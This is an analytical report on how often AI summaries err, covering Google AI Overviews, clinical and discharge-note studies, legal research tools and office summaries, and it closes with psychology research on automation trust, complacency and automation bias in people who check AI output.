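Checking whether sources support an answer is much easier than checking whether it is true, but the evidence that good citations indicate a correct answer is weak. Between Oumi's two rounds, the overviews became more accurate while their citations got worse. The *Times* article reports that the share of correct answers without full support from their sources rose from 37% to 56%. Webb's chart shows the same two numbers, but as shares of all answers to the 158 questions that Oumi could compare across both rounds. As shares of the correct answers, they would be about 42% and 60%. The sample is small, but a rise of that size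 is unlikely to be due to chance.

Agnoli and colleagues compared the share of an overview's statements that its citations supported with the points it earned from the physicians' criteria. The rank correlation was 0.01, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Overviews without citations scored about as well on accuracy and completeness as those with citations (40.4% against 39.2%). The team offers three possible reasons. The web pages may be out of date or at odds with medical consensus. Gemini may rely mostly on what it learned in training. Or the system may write the answer first and look for matching citations afterwards, in which case readers could learn little from a link about where the sentence came from. The data are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

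The lack of a relation between accuracy and citation support is less surprising because overviews lost most of their accuracy points for missing content, and support can only be measured for content that is present. Mistakes by the two automatic graders would also have weakened any real correlation. On short single questions the correlation was slightly positive, at 0.06. Oumi also found more support in correct overviews, where about 68% of claims were supported, than in incorrect ones, where roughly half were. So on simple questions a supported answer is probably a little more likely to be right, but not by enough for support to replace checking the answer.

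A source can also fully support a false answer, as with the answer about the Oxford vaccine trial. Thomas Germain, co-host of a BBC technology podcast, published a blog post that ranked him first among "hot-dog-eating" technology journalists, based on a championship he had invented. The Star reports that when he searched a day later, Google listed him first and cited the made-up win.

### Millions of errors an hour

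Press coverage converted the Oumi audit's 9% error rate into a much more alarming count of wrong answers per hour. The *Times* article reported tens of millions, and TechSpot more than 57 million. The calculation takes a tenth of Google's 5 trillion searches a year, or about 571 million an hour, which is valid only if every search produces an overview.

*Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (Chandler, 2026) gives a ceiling of 225 billion false summaries a year, or about 26 million an hour. This assumes that half of all searches show an overview and that 9% of overviews are wrong. Xu and colleagues measured a much lower share of searches with overviews, 13.7%. At that rate, Google would show about 78 million overviews an hour, and about 7 million would be wrong if the error rate were still 9%.

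Both inputs are uncertain. About half of the searches in the 13.7% sample were about sports, and many consisted only of one or two names. Searches phrased as questions produced an overview 64.7% of the time, so the share across all of Google could be higher or lower. The 9% error rate comes from deliberately hard questions. The smaller claim would hold even if both numbers were much lower. With overviews on 13.7% of searches, an error rate of only 1.3% would still produce a million wrong answers an hour. Reaching "tens of millions" would require much more, such as overviews on about 40% of searches and an error rate as high as on SimpleQA.

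These audits all counted the wrong answers displayed, but none measured how many people read, believed or acted on them.

### What ordinary search would have shown

An error in an overview does the most harm if the reader would otherwise have found the right answer. None of the four audits graded the ordinary search results on the same questions, so they cannot show how many errors the overviews add. Asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google's overview found no record of his induction, although it linked to the organisation's own list with his name on it. A reader who opened that page would have seen that he had been inducted. Ordinary search might not have helped much with the question about the Marley museum, because the Wikipedia page that the overview cited gave both 1986 and 1987.

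The evidence on the quality of the sources is better. Xu and colleagues scored websites for credibility on a scale from 0 to 1, using ratings by experts and the public. The sources cited in overviews averaged 0.73, compared with 0.62 for all first-page results. Half of the first-page links led to social media and other sites without strong editorial control, compared with 14% of the overviews' citations. But people tend to read from the top, and the first ordinary result scored 0.78, slightly higher than the overview's sources for the same searches.

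Agnoli and colleagues compared the overviews' sources with the top five ordinary results for each health question. The ordinary results did better on four of six criteria, such as whether a page had an identifiable author or reviewer with credentials. The Cleveland Clinic made up 8.0% of the ordinary results and 4.7% of the overviews' citations, while the commercial site WebMD was more common in the overviews. The team contrasts these results with those of Xu and colleagues, but the two sets of findings are fairly consistent. The top few links are about as good as the overview's sources or a little better, with only small differences in both studies, and the rest of the page is considerably worse.

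Readers seldom open the pages an overview cites, so good sources help only if the overview conveys their content. Xu and colleagues describe a randomised field experiment in which overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38% and did not make users more satisfied. Google had claimed higher satisfaction in its 2024 blog post *AI Overviews*, based on user feedback. The experiment is better evidence because it compared users with and without overviews.

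Readers can sometimes spot an error in an AI overview from the ordinary search results, without clicking on any of them. Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, searched Google for when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died and got an overview with the claim that there were no credible reports of his death. Punwasi had just seen a news story about the death, and a *Daily Mail* headline about it appeared directly below the overview.

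## Error rates in medical, legal and workplace summaries

A doctor reading a chart summary has no accompanying headline that could reveal an error. Outsiders can't test these tools by typing in questions because the sources, such as recorded consultations, patients' notes and client files, are private. Most figures on error rates come from hospitals testing a product or companies selling one, and far more are available for medicine than for law or office work. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries, gives a range of 1.47% to 61.6% for published hallucination rates. Much of that variation comes from researchers using different denominators to calculate the rates.

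### Notes from a consultation

An ambient scribe is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note the doctor would otherwise type. The 1.47% figure comes from *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, by Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025). They all worked for Tortus AI, a company that makes an ambient scribe. They gave GPT-4 the transcripts of 25 mock consultations with family doctors and tried 18 combinations of instructions and workflow, which produced 450 notes. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. Errors counted as major if, left uncorrected, they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

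A hallucination appeared in 191 of the 12,999 sentences in the notes (1.47%), and 1,712 of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts (3.45%) contained relevant information that the note left out. The notes averaged 3.8 omissions and 0.42 hallucinations each, a ratio of nine to one. The two percentages differ by a factor of only a little over two because the transcripts had nearly four times as many sentences as the notes.

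The doctors rated 44% of the hallucinations as major but only 17% of the omissions, from which Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely to cause harm. That holds for any single error. But omissions were so much more common that the notes contained 286 major omissions and 84 major hallucinations, so a reader would have encountered major omissions more than three times as often.

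The 1.47% is also an average over good and bad set-ups. One experiment, in which GPT-4 broke the transcript into separate facts and then wrote the note from them, produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations. The two best set-ups each produced one or two major hallucinations in 25 notes, and one of them had no major omissions. The team developed these two by testing repeatedly on the same small set of consultations, so results would probably be somewhat worse for new patients.

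*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on real consultations. In the summer of 2024, 31 physicians at UC Davis Health in California used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts. They found an omission in 18%, a hallucination in 11.5%, and in 9.3% something that came up in the visit but was recorded wrongly, such as a spouse's anxiety medication listed as the patient's. About two thirds of the drafts had no faults.

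Nineteen drafts (5.3%) contained an error that the physicians rated 4 or 5 on a five-point scale of risk if left uncorrected. One included an instruction for the patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan. If the other drafts resembled the rated ones, about 400 of the 7,545 had an error this serious. That estimate is rough because the physicians had volunteered for the pilot and rated their own visits from memory, usually a few hours later and without a transcript. A physician who had forgotten a detail would not have noticed that the draft lacked it, so the omission figure in particular may be low.

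### Summaries of written records

Error rates look much worse for summaries of written notes. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 summarise the doctor's note from each of 100 emergency visits in San Francisco. Reviewers found a hallucination in 42% of the summaries and an omission in 47%, and only 33% had no errors.

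But 42% and 1.47% describe nearly the same behaviour. They differ because the first is a percentage of summaries and the second is a percentage of sentences. The reviewers listed 48 hallucinations in the 100 summaries, or 0.48 per summary, and Asgari and colleagues found 0.42 per note with a version of the same model.

The 42% is probably too high for a working hospital, because the researchers had removed identifying details from the notes, and in 15 of the 48 hallucinations GPT-4 filled in a blank this had left. One of those 15 was the most dangerous error in the set. GPT-4 wrote that a patient had vertigo, likely due to a stroke, when the diagnosis was migraine. Most errors were much milder. The average score was 0.57 on a scale from 0 (no potential for harm) to 7 (potential for death), and only the stroke error and two omissions scored 4 or more.

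A preprint from August 2026 uses yet another unit, the atomic claim, which is the smallest statement that can be checked on its own. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), researchers evaluated a summarising tool from Epic, the largest American vendor of patient-record software, across seven hospitals. A detection program split 671 summaries into 40,452 atomic claims and flagged 11.79% of them as hallucinated. Each summary had about 60 claims, and the program flagged about seven of them, around fifteen times the number that the reviewers in San Francisco found per summary.

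How much of that gap is real depends on the detector's accuracy. The researchers compared its results with physicians' judgments on 295 claims from five summaries and found 96.95% agreement, with about nine disagreements. Assuming the same pattern elsewhere, the true rate would be closer to 9% if all nine were false alarms, or 15% if all were misses. Five summaries are too few to show which is more likely, and HallOumi, the detector used on search overviews, was stricter than human coders. A flagged claim may also be trivial. But even half the reported rate would mean three or four unsupported claims per summary.

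In the most recent pilot with a named model, physicians gave safety feedback on 100 summaries of hospital stays. TechTarget reports that they flagged omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%. They rated 88% as having no potential for harm. A table in *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* lists the model as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the fall in hallucinations from 42% to 2% may reflect progress between models, but the figures also depend on how hallucinations are distinguished from inaccuracies, and up to 22% of these summaries had one or the other. Omissions fell much less, from 47% to 25%. They are the most common error in nearly all of these studies, as they were in the comments that Kahl and colleagues collected in San Diego.

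### How doctors compare

Doctors also leave things out and get things wrong. When Asgari and colleagues had clinicians write notes from the same kind of transcript they gave GPT-4, the clinicians' notes contained slightly more hallucinations and fewer omissions than GPT-4's. A measurable error rate alone is therefore not a sufficient reason for a hospital to reject a tool.

Blinded raters often give AI-generated and physician-written summaries about the same score for overall quality. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) compared 292 pairs of summaries at a Dutch academic hospital, one written by a physician and one by GPT-4o inside Epic's software. Both had a median of 14 points out of 15. The AI summaries scored lower on completeness and higher on conciseness, and these differences cancelled out. For a family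 doctor taking over the patient's care, a missing change of medication is surely worse than a redundant paragraph, so the equal medians are less reassuring than they look. When asked whether they would trust each summary for routine use, both reviewers said yes to 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and 85.3% of the AI's.

In studies that count errors, physicians' summaries usually contain fewer than AI summaries. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) covers 100 hospital stays in San Francisco. According to JUCM, an urgent-care journal, the AI summaries averaged 2.91 errors each and the physicians' summaries averaged 1.82, so the AI made 60% more errors. The average error was about equally harmful in both (1.35 and 1.34 on a seven-point scale).

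Quality scores and error counts can rank the same records differently, even within one study. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used 256 acute poisoning cases from a Chinese hospital to compare physicians' records of the senior physician's first ward round with versions written by two newer models, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2. DeepSeek's records got the highest quality score, 24.14 out of 25 against 23.86 for the physicians', but they averaged 2.56 errors each against the physicians' 1.38. Most of the extra errors were omissions. Fabrications were about equally rare in all three groups, and one physician's record listed a blood pressure drug as given when the patient never received it.

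Raters judged that an error could cause permanent harm or worse in eight of DeepSeek's records, five of GPT-5.1's and two of the physicians'. The paper reports this difference as statistically significant (p = 0.02), but a standard chi-squared test on those counts gives about 0.16. The difference is in the same direction as in the other studies, but the counts are too small to establish it.

AI summaries sometimes score higher than human ones. *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* (Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which emergency physicians rated pairs of one-sentence summaries from 99 visits, without knowing whether GPT-4o or a physician had written each one. GPT-4o's summaries averaged 4.18 out of 5 for accuracy, and the physicians' averaged 3.40. However, the raters judged both against the hospital notes that GPT-4o had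 received, so a physician who had talked to the patient might have lost marks for including something true that was not in those notes.

*Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4's and clinicians' summaries of 70 simulated records from British general practice. Raters found 11 inaccuracies in GPT-4's summaries and 12 in the clinicians'. GPT-4 omitted less, but the clinicians scored slightly higher overall (7.39 out of 10 against 7.00). About 90% of the time, raters correctly guessed whether GPT-4 or a clinician had written the summary, so the blinding hardly worked. GPT-4 may have left out so little because each record held only ten visits.

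People outscored AI in other blinded tests. In *Human medical documentation significantly outperforms ChatGPT‐4o in critical clinical dimensions*, human summaries of 20 children's orthopaedic cases scored 5.2 and ChatGPT-4o's scored 4.5. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, physicians' notes scored 4.90 out of 5 for correctness, compared with 4.52 for the AI's.

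None of these comparisons matches how hospitals mean to use the tools, which is to have a doctor correct the draft. Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, came closer. At NYU Langone Health, trainee doctors had three minutes to improve each of two accounts of a patient's stay, one by a physician and one by AI. Senior doctors then compared the edited versions. They found the physician's version freer of invented or erroneous content in 26% of ratings and the AI's in 9.5%, with no difference in the rest. The edited AI versions were more complete. So a rushed edit did not remove the AI's extra errors, though most of the differences were slight. (How well professionals catch such errors in general is a separate question.)

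An error rate alone cannot show that a tool is unsafe, because the alternative also has an error rate. For discharge summaries, the alternative is a physician's own text, and the tools tested so far mostly did somewhat worse on counted errors. For chart summaries, the alternative is harder to define. Clinicians in the British study needed a median of seven minutes to read a record, and a standard appointment there lasts ten. Many doctors presumably skim or skip the notes, and a summary with one omission may well be better than that. None of these studies measured how much doctors miss by skimming, so they cannot show whether chart summaries make patients safer.

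### Legal research

*Hallucination-Free?* (2025), the best-known legal test, is now mostly of historical interest. Magesh and colleagues at Stanford put just over 200 questions to research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two main sellers of legal databases. These tools search real cases and write an answer with citations. The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it stated the law wrongly or cited a source that did not support it. By that definition, Lexis+ AI hallucinated in about 17% of its answers and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research in about 33%.

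Those rates covered whole answers, and some questions deliberately contained false premises, so ordinary research would probably produce fewer errors. The second half of the definition matters more in law than elsewhere. A lawyer who cites a real case in court for something it does not hold has made a serious mistake, even if the legal point is right. The study had no comparison group of lawyers, and both companies have since changed their products.

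A later test, the *Legal AI Report* of February 2025, did include lawyers. Vals AI, which evaluates models, gave the same tasks to several legal products and to practising lawyers. On summarising documents, the best product scored about 77% and the lawyers about 50%. The summaries were scored against a list of required points, so the scores mainly reflect completeness and can't be converted into hallucination rates. This result is compatible with the earlier one, because a tool can cover more of a contract than a lawyer does and still misstate a precedent in one research answer out of six.

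### Research papers and office documents

Overgeneralising is a typical fault in summaries of scientific papers, and a check for invented facts can easily miss it. If a trial found that a drug reduced pain in 200 middle-aged patients, a summary stating that the drug reduces pain adds no name or number but claims more than the trial showed. Peters and Chin-Yee's *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025) checked for this fault by comparing 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in AI summaries as in summaries by human experts.

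More surprisingly, newer models tended to do worse than older ones, and instructions to avoid inaccuracies made the problem worse. Readers may disagree about how serious the fault is, since scientists write about their own results in the same loose way. It matters more in medicine, because a doctor has to know whether a finding applies to a particular patient.

There is little evidence on newer models. NeuronFeed describes a test in which GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 1,800 summaries of 200 clinical trials for doctors, patients and insurers. Its headline gives a hallucination rate of 45%, with unsupported claims as the most common fault. The account is second-hand and does not name the institution responsible, so the figure deserves little weight. Human summaries of research are also an imperfect standard for comparison. *Evaluating large language models on medical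 evidence summarization* reports a higher proportion of fabricated errors (28%) in the human-written summaries than in the models', though it advises caution about that result.

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission, the country's corporate regulator, ran one of the few trials that scored both human and AI summaries of office documents. In early 2024 it had staff and an open model, Llama 2 70B, summarise five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry, with attention to recommendations and mentions of the regulator. Assessors who did not know that AI was involved gave the staff 81% of the available marks and the model 47%. They said the model's summaries missed nuance and context, and sometimes missed the relevant point. Some thought such summaries would create more work because someone would have to go back to the original. The trial was tiny and the model is now several generations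 old, so the result is dated. The design is still useful, and any office could repeat the trial with a current model in a few weeks.

### The rates side by side

| Setting | Unit | Rate | Severity | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mock consultations (Asgari and colleagues) | Sentence of the note; sentence of the transcript | 1.47% hallucinated; 3.45% omitted | 44% and 17% major | Slightly more hallucinations, fewer omissions |
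| Clinic visits (Taylor and colleagues) | Note | 11.5% with a hallucination, 18% with an omission | 5.3% with a serious error | None |
| Emergency visits (Williams and colleagues) | Summary | 42% with a hallucination, 47% with an omission | Average 0.57 out of 7 | None |
| Hospital records (Yesil Science) | Atomic claim | 11.79% flagged | Not reported | None |
| Hospital stays (JUCM) | Summary | 2.91 errors | 1.35 out of 7 per error | 1.82 errors, 1.34 per error |
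| Poisoning cases (Zhu and colleagues) | Record | 2.31 and 2.56 errors | 2.0% and 3.1% high-harm | 1.38 errors, 0.8% high-harm |
| Legal research (Magesh and colleagues) | Answer | 17% and 33% hallucinated | Not graded | None |
| Research papers (Peters and Chin-Yee) | Summary | 26% to 73% overgeneralised, for three models | Not graded | Odds about one fifth as high |
| Inquiry submissions (Australian regulator) | Share of marks | 47% | Not graded | 81% |

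### What makes errors more likely

Long records are the clearest risk, because the software may not use all of the notes in them. The Epic tool in the August preprint drew on an average of 5.8% of the available notes. When researchers had it summarise the same material again, only 37.9% of 385 pairs of summaries had the same meaning, so the information a doctor received depended partly on when they requested the summary.

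The models used at NYU at the time could not process the notes from a whole hospital stay at once, so one model summarised each note, another merged these into daily summaries, and the final summary was based on a list of changes between days. Small and colleagues say that these summaries of summaries often put events in the wrong order. Newer models can take in far more text, so they don't need this workaround. Reading only part of a record is not always a fault. In the emergency study, GPT-4o selected about half of the available notes, including heart tests for breathlessness but not for back pain, and its summaries still scored higher than the physicians'.

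A model summarizing a conversation can easily omit something important because it has to discard most of what was said. In the Tortus study, the transcripts averaged 110 sentences and the notes 29. Noise in the room can also cause errors. *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care* found critical inaccuracies in 6 of 68 notes from an orthopaedic office, and in five of those the software had added background words or fragments of conversation to the patient's note.

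Specialised vocabulary also raises the rate. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* gives hallucination rates of 23% to 25% on reports of operations to remove clots from the brain. Nearly half of those hallucinations put the blocked vessel on the wrong side, and many of the rest named the wrong vessel. Such reports repeat "left", "right" and many similar vessel names, which are easy to mix up. The language of the notes also affects the rate. In *Performance of Open-Source Large Language Models in Psychiatry*, 30.2% of the clues that a model drew from Korean interview notes had no support in the text, compared with 13.4% when it worked from English translations. In one case, the model changed "mother" to "grandmother".

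Models also invent more when the format requires information that the source lacks. Asgari and colleagues and Williams and colleagues both found that hallucinations were concentrated in the plan, the part of the note that sets out treatment and follow-up. For emergency patients, GPT-4 added specialist appointments and warnings about when to return that were not in the source. Discharge summaries usually include both, which is probably why the model added them. Letting the model mark missing details as "unknown" seems to help. When the Tortus team did this with GPT-4, along with some changes of style, major hallucinations fell from four to one and major omissions from 24 to 10.

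Checking a summary only against the medical record will miss any errors the summary repeats from that record. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a test of nine models with more than a million prompts, in which the models could repeat false medical claims that researchers had placed in realistic hospital notes.

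## How people come to trust automation

For decades before language models, psychologists studied how people supervise fallible machines, mostly in aircraft, ships and factories. A pilot using an autopilot is in much the same position as a doctor reading an AI summary of a patient's chart, because the system is usually right and the person has other work to do besides checking it.

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of this research, gives examples of people who relied on machines too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost their benefits. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) call too much reliance misuse and too little reliance disuse. They call it abuse when designers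 and managers introduce automation without regard for how it affects people's work. An example would probably be a hospital that told its doctors to verify every AI summary but gave them no time to do it.

False alarms often cause disuse, and they are hard to avoid when the problem is rare. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a test of Epic's warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The system flagged 33% of the patients with sepsis and 17% of those without it. Because few patients had sepsis, only 12% of the alerts were correct. At the same rates, about two thirds of the alerts would have been correct if half the patients had had sepsis.

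### What trust is based on

Lee and See define trust as an attitude in which a person expects a machine or someone else to help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Trust affects how much people rely on a system, but so do workload, available time and self-confidence. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do.

Someone whose trust is about right on average can still trust particular outputs too much or too little. Lee and See add two measures: resolution, which is how much trust changes when the system's capability changes, and specificity, which is how much trust differs between parts of the system or moments in time. A doctor whose trust has low specificity would trust the treatment plan in an AI-written note as much as the rest of it, although hallucinations tend to concentrate in the plan.

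According to Lee and See, trust in automation has three bases:

- **Performance** is what the system does, including its track record.
- **Process** is how the system works, and whether its method suits the situation.
- **Purpose** is why its designers built it, and whether people are using it for that.

Trust that rests on only one basis tends to be fragile. Readers of AI summaries can't easily judge the software's performance, because they don't notice most of the errors, and few of them know how it chooses its material. Their trust may therefore depend heavily on its purpose. A doctor might reasonably assume that the hospital would not have installed a tool that was unfit for summarising charts. This explanation is a guess, but it would account for why people trust a new tool before they have seen how well it performs.

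### Complacency and attention

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested how well people notice the failures of a system they are supervising. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a PC for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

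After about 20 minutes, participants whose automated routine had constant reliability detected substantially fewer of its failures than those whose routine varied in reliability. The constant group included people whose routine was consistently poor, so a good track record alone does not explain the difference. When monitoring was the only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability varied.

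The second result, from Parasuraman and Manzey's (2010) review of the later studies, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, suggests that complacency has more to do with attention than with character. Complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not remove it. A doctor who reads summaries between patients while a phone rings is working under the conditions in which monitoring fails.

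Personality seems to affect how well people notice automation's failures. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability was constant, while low scorers detected only 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the system, but say this needs more research.

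Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output instead of looking for and weighing other evidence. In studies of simulated flight, the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier distinguished two kinds of error it leads to. A person makes an error of omission by missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a doctor never asks about a kidney transplant because an AI summary of the patient's record does not mention it. A person makes an error of commission by following a wrong instruction, as when a doctor prescribes a drug because the summary wrongly lists it.

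### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured errors of commission among specialists. They had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a grade supposedly suggested by an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

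| Radiologists' experience | Graded correctly when the suggestion was correct | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of the images when the suggestion was wrong. The least experienced group was the most likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious an image was.

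The 60-point drop among the least experienced radiologists overstates the harm from bad advice. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the study did not compare them with radiologists working without AI, and correct suggestions probably helped them reach 79.7% accuracy. If they would have graded 60% of the images correctly on their own, good advice raised their accuracy by about 20 points and bad advice lowered it by about 40. Sánchez adds that wrong suggestions were far more common in the study than in systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the grades.

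In a smaller experiment in Sánchez's review, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases both with and without AI. Among cancers that the AI had missed, the readers found a median of 71% on their own and 39% with the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that eye tracking showed the readers looked at such cases less often and for less time, which suggests how these errors of omission came about. The researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, so the effect may not be the same size in a clinic, but the change in gaze is what the attention theory predicts.

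People can be as credulous towards human experts as towards machines. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice impaired physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. AI can still help radiologists. In a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists. Even radiologists who usually follow bad advice can gain overall if bad advice is rare enough.

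### When a correction takes effort

A much larger experiment tested whether people accept wrong suggestions to save themselves work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers check figures for greenhouse gas emissions in ten tables from company reports. For each table, participants saw a value "according to the AI" and had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had chosen the values themselves. When participants judged a value wrong, half of them only had to mark it, while the other half also had to type in the right one.

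Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) cite this experiment in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of AI risks by more than 100 experts. They report that participants corrected fewer errors when corrections took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI. Both statements are true, but the effort effect was weak and did not make the work less accurate. Participants who had to type in the corrected value handled 68% of suggestions correctly, against 66% for the others, because they also rejected fewer correct values. The two groups did not differ in accuracy in a statistical model that accounted for age, attitudes and other factors.

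The link with attitudes is stronger evidence of bias, since people who liked AI accepted more wrong values and were less accurate. But only 1,230 participants completed the attitude survey, and the researchers could not assign attitudes at random. The result also fits poorly with the older finding that people who scored high on complacency caught more failures.

Two other manipulations had no clear effect. One was a £0.75 bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants, a weak incentive worth about 7.5 pence to someone with an average chance of winning. The other was whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong, which did not change how people handled the remaining seven. Bengio and colleagues write that early experience with a system strongly shapes later behaviour, and this experiment is evidence against that, at least for short tasks. This may be because participants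 apparently got no feedback, so the wrong suggestions could lower their trust only if they noticed the errors.

Participants also missed some errors for reasons unrelated to trust. They caught 82% of wrong or misspelt values and about 77% of values from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. More suspicion would probably not have helped much with the last group.

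### Why rare errors are harder to spot

In all of these experiments, errors were much more common than they should be in a working product. Four of the last seven emissions tables, for example, had a wrong value. The high error rate probably makes people look more vigilant than they would be in ordinary use, because errors are harder to find when they are rare.

In laboratory searches run by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people who looked for an object in cluttered images missed it much more often when few of the images contained it than when half did. They also gave up sooner on images where they had found nothing. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises a similar concern about radiologists, who may unknowingly change how readily they call a scan abnormal if AI sorts the scans so that some reading lists contain more cancers than usual.

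Part of the effect would occur even with a perfectly attentive reader. Suppose each summary gives the reader an impression of how wrong it seems, as a score. Sound summaries average 0 and faulty ones average 2, both with a standard deviation of 1, so the two groups overlap. The reader objects when the score passes a threshold. If a share p of the summaries is faulty, the threshold that produces the fewest mistakes is

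threshold = 1 + ½ ln((1 − p)/p)

When half of the summaries are faulty, the best threshold is 1, and the reader catches 84% of the faulty ones. When 5% are faulty, the best threshold rises to about 2.5, and the reader catches 32%. In a batch of 1,000 summaries with 50 faulty ones, this reader would miss 34 and wrongly object to about 6 good ones. Keeping the threshold at 1 would reduce the misses to 8 but cause about 150 false alarms.

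So a reader who wants to be right as often as possible should let most errors pass when errors are rare. This no longer makes sense if a missed error does much more harm than a false alarm. At a 5% error rate, the best threshold is 1 again if a miss is 19 times as harmful as a false alarm.

### When checking pays

The same reasoning applies to opening the source at all. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, describe models in which people decide whether to rely on a system by weighing how likely it is to be right, how likely they are to be right themselves, and what is at stake. In a simple version, a check pays when

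p × d × L > c

A check is worth making when p × d × L is greater than c, where p is the chance that the output contains an error that matters, d is the chance that the check would catch it, L is the loss if nobody catches it, and c is the effort the check takes. Suppose that p is 0.05, close to the share of draft notes in which physicians at UC Davis found a serious error, and that a check takes three minutes and catches 70% of errors. If an uncaught error would cause 20 minutes of extra work, the check saves 0.05 × 0.7 × 20 = 0.7 minutes on average, which is less than the three minutes it takes. If the error would cause 600 minutes of extra work, the check saves 21 minutes on average and is well worth making.

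The break-even loss is 3 ÷ (0.05 × 0.7), or about 86 minutes. A reader would spend that long checking for each error caught, because finding one would take about 29 three-minute checks. Few people would keep that up for errors that take 20 minutes to fix.

The person who does the check may not be the one who would lose the 600 minutes. A doctor spends three minutes checking, but if an error gets through, the patient gets the wrong treatment or a colleague has to correct the record. If the doctor valued other people's time at less than about a seventh of their own, the check would no longer seem worthwhile, although it would still save time overall. Most doctors surely care more about their patients than that, but a stranger who forwards an AI summary of a report may not care as much about its readers.

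The chance of catching an error, d, matters as much as the error rate. For errors that take knowledge of the rules to spot, like those in the emissions tables, d would be closer to 0.31 than 0.7, and the break-even loss would rise to about 194 minutes. Relying on AI may also lower d over time. Sánchez describes a study of colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish endoscopy centres. Doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 28.4% of them before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was a before-and-after comparison over a few months, so differences in the patients or the season may explain some of the fall.

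### Bias or a sensible saving of effort

Saving effort explains quite a lot of this behaviour. In the flight simulator, participants monitored well when they had nothing else to do, but each extra task made it harder to check the gauges. The online workers made fewer corrections when each one took longer. Experienced radiologists had better reason to trust their own judgement, and they resisted wrong suggestions more often. The similar response to AI and human advice is also consistent with this explanation, because following a source that is usually right is normally a good policy.

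It does not explain everything. Someone who only weighed costs should have watched a consistently poor routine closely, yet the constant group in the simulator included people with such a routine. Views of AI in general should not have affected how people checked a number in a table in front of them. Parasuraman and Manzey also conclude that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, and a sensible effort-saver would presumably respond to a warning that the system makes mistakes. (Physicians with 20 hours of training in AI still reasoned worse when a language model's advice contained errors, though that trial had no untrained group for comparison.)

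The two accounts are compatible, because people can weigh costs sensibly and still start from a wrong estimate of p. An experiment could separate them by telling participants the true error rate and varying what an error costs. None of the experiments above did this properly, and the £0.75 bonus was too small to test the effect of stakes. The mammogram results are ambiguous for the same reason. After ten correct suggestions in a row, an inexperienced radiologist might reasonably have concluded that the system read mammograms better than they did.

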